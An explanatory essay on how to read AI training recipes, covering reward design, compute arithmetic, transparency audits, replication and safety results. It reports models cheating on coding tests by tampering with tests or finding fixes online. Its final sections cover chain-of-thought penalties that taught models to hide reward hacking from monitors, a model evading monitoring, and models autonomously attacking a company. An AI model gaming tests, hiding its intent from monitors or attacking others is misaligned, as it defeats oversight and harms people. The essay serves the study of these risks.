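A list of post-training stages shows where a model may have picked up a skill or habit. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both trained specialist models and then combined them. Microsoft AI trained one model for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' answers, and finished with a lighter round of reinforcement learning.

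DeepSeek combined more than ten specialists by a different method, called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it so that its probabilities for the next token move closer to a specialist's. The quantity to minimize is

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *D*(student ‖ specialist *i*),

where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of specialist *i*. DeepSeek describes the weights *w*ᵢ as typically reflecting each specialist's importance. An engineer working from that description knows the method but would have to choose the weights.

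Both companies base their reinforcement learning on a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Microsoft AI normally uses 128 attempts per problem. If 32 of them succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The company trains only on problems that the model solves in 10% to 80% of attempts, because the model learns little when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

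The reward itself tells readers what the developer encouraged. Microsoft AI adds a bonus for reasoning in English to the reward for solving the task, and subtracts a penalty for length:

length penalty = 0.25 × success rate on the problem × (answer length / maximum length).

The length penalty is smaller on problems the model rarely solves, so the model has less reason to be brief on hard problems. An answer of half the maximum length loses 0.1 points if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 if it solves it 10% of the time. Microsoft AI dropped the penalty in the last stage, when it allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. An engineer can copy the penalty formula directly. An auditor can see that the English bonus depends on the chain of thought, so training put some direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

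DeepSeek is less precise about rewards. For tasks that a program can't easily check, it had the model judge answers against written criteria, and also trained the model to judge. It writes that this worked with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could mean hundreds or many thousands.

Environments are the practice settings in which a model acts and receives rewards. For programming, Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and kept 4.87 million that had tests and a linked problem report. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these. After checks of the tests and known solutions, 265,617 remained, from 94,044 projects.

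This account helps readers interpret the model's scores on SWE-bench and similar tests, because the model had practised on a very large number of tasks in almost the same format. The company also generated synthetic programming tasks at this stage, so its exclusion of text written by language models from pre-training does not apply to the whole recipe.

Microsoft AI also describes how its models cheated in these environments by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's history, or tampering with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted later entries from the history, and restored altered test files before grading. It acknowledges that some tampering remains hard to prevent, such as changing how the testing software compares results.

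### Ablations and failed attempts

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient while keeping the rest the same. Ablations are a recipe's best evidence of what each ingredient contributes.

Microsoft AI reports the results of many of its ablations as an "efficiency gain". It first measures how the prediction error of its existing design falls as compute increases. If a new design reaches a certain error with compute *C*′, and the existing design would need compute *C* to match it, the gain is *C*/*C*′. A gain above 1 means the new design needs less compute to reach that error.

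In one example, the company considered using expert layers with a shared expert throughout the network, instead of expert layers in every second layer. The gain was 1.03 in arithmetic operations but 0.82 in training time, because the alternative ran less efficiently on the company's hardware, so it kept the existing design. The report gives enough detail to show why a developer with different chips or software might reasonably choose the alternative.

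The same report describes a prediction about data, based on small experiments, that failed at scale. Microsoft AI trained two models, each with 23 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens. The models differed only in how the data sources were weighted. One mix had extra science and mathematics, and the other was about half code. The first mix had done better on science questions in the small experiments and was ahead early in the large run, but the code-heavy mix overtook it on the science test around halfway through.

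The company suspects two sources, which contain good material but many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the other. A small model may benefit from such material, while a larger one may run out of new things to learn from it. This is a hypothesis, since the company does not describe a run with only those two sources removed.

The result should make readers cautious about small experiments in other recipes. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues chose the data mix by training many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, then fitting equations to predict how other mixes would perform. The final models were at least hundreds of times larger. The mix may still be good, but experiments at that scale can't establish that it was the best one for a model with 32 billion parameters.

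Reports of failed attempts can save other developers a lot of money. When DeepSeek's training error jumped suddenly, going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek then tried using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters to decide which experts should process each token. This slowed training by about 20% while it was active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this and limiting SwiGLU values kept training stable, but that the company doesn't fully understand why.

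### An audit of 41 releases

Few developers describe their pre-training data as fully as the OLMo team. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman compared releases from 17 model families on 24 requirements from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their search closed on August 29, 2026. Fifteen of the requirements concern data: its acquisition (seven), processing (three), and properties (five). The other nine concern compute (four), methods (three), whether the model derives from another (one), and train-test overlap (one).

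The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. The averages hide large differences between requirements:

| Requirement | Open weights (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of pre-training | 27 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Shares of the main domains in the data | 0 | 3 |
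| Compute used in the final run | 0 | 2 |
| Enough information to obtain the data again | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with every reported test | 0 | 0 |

Developers usually disclose how much data they used, but much less often what it consisted of. Of the 37 releases that met the requirement on the amount of data, only five also met a requirement on languages or domains.

Two points of the gap come from counting access to data and code in both the grouping and the score. All 14 fully open releases met those two requirements, and no open-weight release did.

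Another four requirements concern data from the developer's own users and data licensed from others. A developer can earn these points by stating that it used none, which is easier if it publishes all its sources. Removing all six requirements changes the averages to 10.2 and 5.0, which shrinks the gap by about half but leaves fully open releases well ahead.

The audit also compared successive releases in ten model families. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Overall, newer releases met 28 requirements that their predecessors had not, and failed 38 that their predecessors had met. Such a failure means only that the documents that apply to the newer model don't meet the requirement. The developer may have kept the same methods and withdrawn nothing.

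Meta's Llama 1 scored 10 points, Llama 2 scored 6, and Llama 3.1 scored 8. For Llama 1, Meta named seven data sources, including Common Crawl, at 67%, and Wikipedia, at 4.5%. For Llama 2, Meta described only a new mix of public sources. Llama 2 lost seven of Llama 1's points, including all three for data processing, and gained three others, including one for the languages in the data. Llama 3.1 regained the processing points and one for hardware but lost the points for languages and user data. Meta did give the shares of four categories of Llama 3.1's data, such as code and general knowledge, but these were too broad to earn a point for domains.

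DeepSeek's score stayed at 6 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. With DeepSeek-V3, the company lost two points for data processing and gained one for hardware. It lost the hardware point with V3.2. With V4-Flash, the only V4 model in the audit, it lost the point for stating whether the model derives from another. The three remaining points are for the amount of data, the stages and the training objectives.

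*DeepSeek-V4* refers readers to the V3 report for many details. Islam and Zaman accept explicit references to earlier documents, but these references could not restore the processing points because the V3 report had not received them either.

The three OLMo releases scored 15, 17 and 17. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the second release already included the full training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. OLMo 3 received the same total, but six items changed. The institute gained points for naming its web crawler and opt-out rules, for the domains in its data, and for hardware. It lost points for total compute, for the provider of the computers, and for stating whether the model derives from another. Researchers studying energy use and those studying copyright would therefore disagree about which release is better documented.

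Yes-or-no scoring can hide useful information. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 but got no point for compute, because it did not explain how it had measured or estimated that figure. OLMo 3 got no point for duration. Ettinger and colleagues break the 56 days down by stage, but the requirement also covers total hardware hours, and the team chose to report elapsed time instead. Readers can make a good estimate of the hours from the number of chips and days.

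The scoring procedure also has weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors checked every decision. The second author reviewed existing records rather than scoring the releases independently, so the paper has no measure of how often two people would agree. A missed document or a strict reading could easily explain a one-point difference, but is unlikely to explain a gap of five or ten points.

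The sample is also unrepresentative because Islam and Zaman normally included only models with a technical report, which probably makes disclosure look better than it is across all releases. They scored only what was disclosed about pre-training, so DeepSeek's account of its specialists and Microsoft AI's reward formulas would earn no points. MAI-Thinking-1 is not among the 41 releases, but it would probably earn points for hardware and provider, two of the requirements that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not meet.

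### Why a long report can score low

The DeepSeek-V4 report runs to more than 50 pages, but the audit gave V4-Flash 3 points out of 24. DeepSeek spends about nine pages on the software and systems for training and running its models, including three ways to store information from earlier requests on disk, while the section on building the pre-training data takes less than one page. Microsoft AI spends about nine pages of its report's main text on data and how it chose the mixture, and adds an appendix on processing.

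Sixteen of the 24 requirements concern data, including its overlap with tests, so a developer that said nothing about its data could score at most 8, even if it described everything else perfectly. None of the requirements is about architecture, the optimizer or how the company runs the finished model, which are the subjects DeepSeek covers best.

Despite the report's low score, an engineer who wants to process long texts more cheaply will find more useful detail in it than in many higher-scoring documents. But a copyright holder can't use those details to find out which books DeepSeek used, nor can a researcher use them to find out whether the model trained on a particular benchmark. A report's length and technical difficulty are poor guides to whether it contains such information.

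### Questions a recipe cannot answer

Even a complete recipe doesn't show how well the model works. Microsoft AI knew every detail of its two data mixes and still misjudged which would do better on science questions in a full-size model. Outside readers with the same information would have no better basis for a prediction, so they would need test results for the finished model.

Safety also has to be tested. According to its recipe, Microsoft AI trained a specialist model for helpfulness and safety and blocked several ways of cheating on programming tasks. The finished model may still comply with dangerous requests or look for shortcuts. The training may have failed to change some behaviour, or the final stages may have weakened what the specialist had learned.

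A recipe may also leave unclear which ingredient caused an improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2, but its base version did better on most of the company's tests. It scored 68.3 to the older model's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but 56.8 to 63.9 on BigCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek credits "architectural improvements, refined data quality, and training optimizations". All of these changed between the two models, so readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

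DeepSeek could separate the effects of the new architecture and the new data by training the old architecture on the new data, or the new architecture on the old data. Outsiders can't run either experiment without the data. They could run a similar one with OLMo 3, whose data and code are public, but retraining its larger model would take weeks on hundreds of chips.

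## Checking a recipe by arithmetic and by repetition

Few readers can afford to retrain a large model, but anyone can check whether the numbers in its recipe are consistent. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes two ways to estimate training compute. One counts the operations needed to train the model, based on its size and the amount of data. The other calculates how many operations the hardware could have performed, based on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If a developer publishes enough figures for both, readers can check that the first estimate doesn't exceed the second.

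### Six operations per parameter per token

Training software processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Nearly all the work is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the results, so each parameter requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition.

In the backward pass, the software works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It needs two results for each parameter: how the error depends on the parameter itself, and how it depends on the number that the parameter multiplied. The second result lets the software continue back to the layer before. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, shows that each result again costs two operations. The backward pass therefore costs four operations per parameter and the forward pass two, which gives the rule

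*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. OpenAI used the same count for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, and a reader who used the larger number would overestimate its compute 18 times.

The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives fuller counts for three Llama 2 models on texts of 4,096 tokens, and these are 12% to 20% higher than the rule's estimates.

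The operation count is different for reinforcement learning because the model has to generate its answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass to generate each token and another to compare it with a reference model. Each pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so with the usual six for training, the total is ten.

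A larger omission is everything outside the run itself. The rule doesn't count small experiments, abandoned runs or the work of generating synthetic data.

### Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, published the recipe for its open-weight model Trinity Large in February 2026. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give it 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The rule gives

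6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Readers can check the 13 billion too, because the report gives the dimensions of the layers. Each expert has three 3,072-by-3,072 matrices, or 28.3 million parameters. In 54 of the 60 layers, every token goes through five experts, which makes 7.6 billion parameters. The simpler networks in the other six layers add 0.7 billion, attention adds 3.8 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 1.2 billion, for a total of 13.3 billion. Counting all 257 experts in each of the 54 layers, instead of five, raises the total to 399 billion, which fits the stated 400 billion.

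This calculation also reveals a small inconsistency in the report. The attention part of each layer has 48 "heads" that work in parallel. The text's definition of head width gives 64, but the table of settings lists 128. With a width of 64, the model would have only about 11.4 billion active parameters, so the table is probably right. Anyone can check this by downloading the weights.

For the hardware half of the check, Sirovatka and colleagues write that Arcee trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, but they don't say for how long. The Decoder reports the company's figure of 33 days, which makes 1.62 million chip-hours. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives about 227 trillion operations per second per chip.

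According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the chip's peak is about 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Arcee had planned to use an 8-bit format but switched to BF16, which uses 16 bits, after its early runs became unstable. Chips like these do BF16 calculations at about half the speed, so the relevant peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second. Arcee's chips averaged 10% of that.

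That share is low but not suspicious. The B300 was brand new, and Sirovatka and colleagues describe recurring chip faults and versions of the training software that ran slowly on it. Chips also tend to spend more time exchanging data when a model uses few of its parameters for each token. The 33 days may include interruptions.

The check can catch an impossible claim, or one wrong by a factor of ten, but with a share this low it can't catch one wrong by a factor of two. At full speed, the run would have taken a little over three days, so a reader could have rejected a claim that it took two days. But if Arcee had reported 34 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, its chips would have needed to average 20% of peak, which is also believable.

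The batch sizes allow one more test. Arcee processed about 101 million tokens per step for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 134 million per step after that, or roughly 139,000 steps in total. Over 33 days, each step would take about 20 seconds. That fits Arcee's alarm, which alerted engineers if three minutes passed without a completed step.

None of these calculations covers the failed runs. The report's abstract states that all three Trinity models "completed training with zero loss spikes", meaning no sudden jumps in the training error, but this describes only the runs that Arcee finished. In the first few attempts at Trinity Large, the model came to use some experts heavily and others very little, and it stopped improving. Short of time, Arcee made six changes at once, and the next run worked. Arcee never tested the changes separately, so an engineer who wants to repeat the run should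 copy all six, even though some may have made no difference.

The total also excludes the computation used to generate Arcee's synthetic data. Its partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens by having language models rewrite web pages, code and other documents. If those models had 13 billion active parameters, generating the text would have taken about 2 × 10²³ operations, or a sixth as many as the training run.

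### DeepSeek-V3

The same method works on the better-known recipe in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), which lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and dividing by the chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second per chip.

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in BF16 and twice that in FP8. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8 and kept attention and some other parts in more precise formats. Its chips averaged 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak. A share near 100% would be unrealistic. DeepSeek says that sending data between chips would have taken about as long as the calculations, so it designed a schedule to do both at once.

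The published figures for OLMo 3 provide a useful comparison.

| Model | FLOP by the rule | Chip-hours | Operations per second per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 343 trillion | 35% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 million (H100) | 254 trillion | 26% |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.62 million (B300) | 227 trillion | 10% |

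DeepSeek's chips performed better than OLMo's, but the gap is too small to raise suspicion of undisclosed hardware. The OLMo figure counts elapsed days, including delays, and OLMo's chips did not benefit from FP8.

Some of the other numbers in DeepSeek's report agree with each other exactly. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On its 2,048 chips, this would take 54 days, which fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months. DeepSeek may well have calculated some of these figures from the others, so the agreement rules out a typing error but adds little independent evidence.

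*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the figures independently, using general formulas that predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's total was 2.8 million chip-hours, including the later stages. The paper calls this agreement "remarkably good", but the chip-hour prediction depends on an assumed speed, which works out at about 320 trillion operations per second per chip. The agreement therefore mainly shows that DeepSeek's speed was ordinary.

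### The $5.6 million misunderstanding

DeepSeek converted its chip-hours into dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run, excluding salaries and data. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the costs "include only the official training" and exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Post-training used one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the table also leaves out the cost of training that model.

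Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of building a leading model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written that February, put it at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. In September, *LLMs4All* (2025) still compared it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Such comparisons are fair only if both figures cover the same costs, and neither paper mentions what DeepSeek's figure leaves out.

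On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, and other technology stocks also fell as investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier, so the figure alone can't explain the timing. The strong results and sudden popularity of DeepSeek's R1 model, released on January 20, probably mattered at least as much.

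At the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost about $1.6 million per 10²⁴ operations and OLMo 3's cost about $2.2 million, which makes DeepSeek-V3 look efficient but not extraordinary. DeepSeek kept the total cost low mainly by using few active parameters for a model of that quality, which reduced the number of operations needed.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes an automated fact-check that describes the $5.6 million figure as a "community-derived estimate" missing from DeepSeek's paper, but the figure is in the first table of that paper.

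According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published that September, DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Readers could misread this figure in the same way, because it excludes the training of V3's base version, which DeepSeek used as the starting point for R1 and which had already taken more than 2.6 million chip-hours. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Outsiders would find the figure harder to check by arithmetic, since they would need to know how many tokens the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

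Some coverage of Trinity Large made the opposite error. VentureBeat reports that Arcee committed $20 million to "a single 33-day training run". For one run, that would be more than $12 per chip-hour, six times the price DeepSeek assumed for its older chips. Arcee had given $20 million as the full cost of four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. Comparing that figure with DeepSeek's $5.6 million would therefore mean comparing most of a company's spending with the rental bill for one run.

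### Rebuilding DeepSeek's reinforcement learning

Arithmetic can check the size of a training run, but someone has to try the method to find out whether it works. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attempted this in *DAPO* with the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 models.

DeepSeek had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues started with the same model and the published GRPO algorithm. Their first full attempt scored 30. They then added five changes, one after another:

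| Change | Score after adding it |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more probable faster | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Drop problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The software normally penalized answers that it cut off at a maximum length, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Ignoring these answers removed that misleading signal. Yu and colleagues later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the limit of 20,480.

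The second change is to GRPO's safety limit, which normally lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012, so unusual reasoning steps become more likely only slowly, and the model's attempts soon become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the limit on increases to 28% and left the limit on decreases unchanged.

GRPO also averages the learning signal within each answer before combining the answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, which makes it harder for the model to learn good patterns, or unlearn bad ones, from long reasoning. The fourth change in the table gives all tokens the same weight.

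The last change had the largest effect. Like Microsoft AI, Yu and colleagues avoided problems that were too easy or too hard to learn from. As the model improved, it solved more problems in all 16 attempts, so they kept drawing new problems until each batch contained only those it solved in some attempts but not all.

They also had to prepare their own data, so they collected 17,000 mathematics problems and rewrote them to have whole-number answers, which a program can grade reliably. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, they asked for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19.

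The final model scored 50, beating DeepSeek's 47 with half as many training steps. That lead is small, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The rise from 30 to 50 is much more convincing. The contribution of each change is less certain, because Yu and colleagues added the changes in one order and measured them on the same 30 problems. Dropping uninformative problems might have added less if they had done it first.

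Yu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have left critical details out of its paper. Their first result supports this, because a capable team that followed the published method fell 17 points short. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek used these five changes, since DeepSeek may have overcome the same difficulties in other ways or had better training problems. *DAPO* is good evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning works outside DeepSeek, but weak evidence about how DeepSeek did it.

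Yu and colleagues released their code and data, and other recipes have since included changes similar to DAPO's. For Instella-MoE, AMD raised the limit on probability increases, weighted tokens equally and filtered out problems that gave no learning signal. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* reports that reinforcement learning and a final round of distillation raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 77.1 to 83.7. AMD also changed other parts of the algorithm, so the gain does not measure the value of DAPO's ideas alone.

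AMD also built on the OLMo 3 recipe, using data from that project in mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but with its own chips and a different architecture. Preference optimization didn't transfer directly. It made AMD's model worse until the company switched off the mechanism that balances work between experts, which the OLMo 3 models do not have. AMD's experience shows that much of a published recipe can work for another team. But AMD wasn't trying to recreate OLMo 3, so its results can't confirm the details of how the Allen Institute made that model.

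### What one rerun can establish

A recipe is much harder to repeat when a team has only the written description. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce the main claims of machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded in 41% of cases when it had the original code, data and weights, but the best rate was 15% when agents had to rebuild the method from the paper.

These failures don't show that most of the papers were wrong or incomplete, because the agents left most of their computing budget unused and the strongest of the four was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The leading models of late 2026 might do better. The drop from 41% to 15% is more informative than either rate because it suggests how much of a working method is in the code and data rather than the text.

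Repeating a recipe exactly can give different results, because training starts from random numbers and usually presents the data in random order. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models with four amounts of data and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times. When they trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples to detect false answers, most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required standard, and several were close to guessing.

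A single rerun of that recipe would fail about one time in five, even though the description is correct. A reader who saw only a successful rerun might wrongly think the recipe was reliable. Ruling out occasional failures takes many repetitions. A recipe that fails 5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Publishers rarely provide this information. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 popular fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found that only three of the model cards gave results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training failed. Their experiments used small datasets and fairly small models, so the failure rates they found may not apply to a large pre-training run. Almost nobody can afford to repeat a run of that size once, let alone 59 times.

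A successful rerun also doesn't show that the developer made the released model the way it describes. Two different recipes can produce similar scores, and a developer could publish working code that differs from what it ran. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters whose developers released the weights and code. Anyone with suitable data and computers can run the code to train a similar model, but the evidence of how the developers produced the released weights is in their internal logs, saved checkpoints and records of training sessions.

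When a developer publishes checkpoints from throughout a training run, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 3, outsiders can check the recipe by repeating part of the run. They could load one checkpoint, train it on the next portion of the released data and compare the result with the next published checkpoint. This would cost far less than a full rerun. The two would probably not match exactly, because hardware and software differ and the released data is a reconstruction, but a large discrepancy would be a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

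## When a training detail changes what a test result means

A customer choosing between programming models can often ignore the recipe, because a score from a similar harness is useful however the developer trained the model. Safety results are harder to interpret without the recipe, because training can remove a bad behaviour or only the signs of it that testers look for, and the test result may be the same in both cases.

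### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here means reward hacking, such as making a faulty program pass its tests. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, which a reader who didn't know about the penalty could take as a sign that the model was learning to behave better. Over the same run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

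Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs are a good measure of real shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is probably much larger than this fall because it measures how often hacking-related words appeared, and a model can mention a shortcut once instead of several times.

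A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned in its reasoning would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. It would also have raised slightly fewer alarms at the end, so anyone counting alarms would have thought the model had improved when it was taking more shortcuts.

Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning can teach it to hide them, because it can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by not mentioning the shortcut. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes the tests and loses 1 point if the grader sees a shortcut discussed in the reasoning. Suppose also that, on a hard task, honest work passes 20% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.2 points on average, a shortcut the model discusses earns 0, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1. Reinforcement learning makes the highest-earning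 behaviour more common, which here is the unmentioned shortcut. If the grader could not see the reasoning, both kinds of shortcut would earn 1 point, and training would not favour hiding the shortcut.

Google compared this run with a similar one where the reasoning was not visible, and hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant there. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to find more shortcuts whether or not anyone grades its reasoning.

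The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so a customer can't conclude that Gemini 4 Argon hides a third of its shortcuts.

OpenAI had warned of the same problem in 2025, when it found that strong supervision of written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that OpenAI itself later let the rewards for some of its models depend on their written reasoning by accident. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

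Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview were affected and counts this as at least the second such incident at the company. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the model's reasoning changed. Readers can't infer the size of that effect from the accident alone, because Google found a large effect in its run and OpenAI found none that it could clearly detect. But after such an accident, readers should give less weight to a statement that monitors saw little sign of bad intent in the model's reasoning, unless the developer has also measured how often the model misbehaves without showing it in its reasoning.

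### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributed this to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

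A possible third explanation is recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer. The technology publication The Information reported on September 1, two days before the release, that Astra used it. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through every layer once, while a looped one passes it through some of the same layers again before producing its output.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs each token through its 22 layers twice. It does about as much calculation per token as a model with 44 different layers, but its layers have only about half as many parameters in total.

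Looping and written reasoning both let a model do more calculation before it answers. People can read the written steps, but the information that passes from one loop to the next is a long list of numbers. Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

The report alarmed several safety researchers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

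Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard on monitorability.

How serious that worry is depends partly on how much a competitor would gain by copying the technique. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. Raschka describes a more careful comparison from September 2026, which kept compute per token and total parameters about equal. In that comparison, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error. Even the smaller reduction would tempt a company that trains on 100,000 chips, but it is a weaker reason to give up readable reasoning.

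Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's calculations was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Kahn says that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers also told him the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

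Depth is the number of calculations a model performs one after another for each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why Pachocki's figure is reassuring. GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Doubling the depth doubles the number of calculations a model can do in sequence, while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning can multiply that number by about 1,000, because each token can build on the ones before it.

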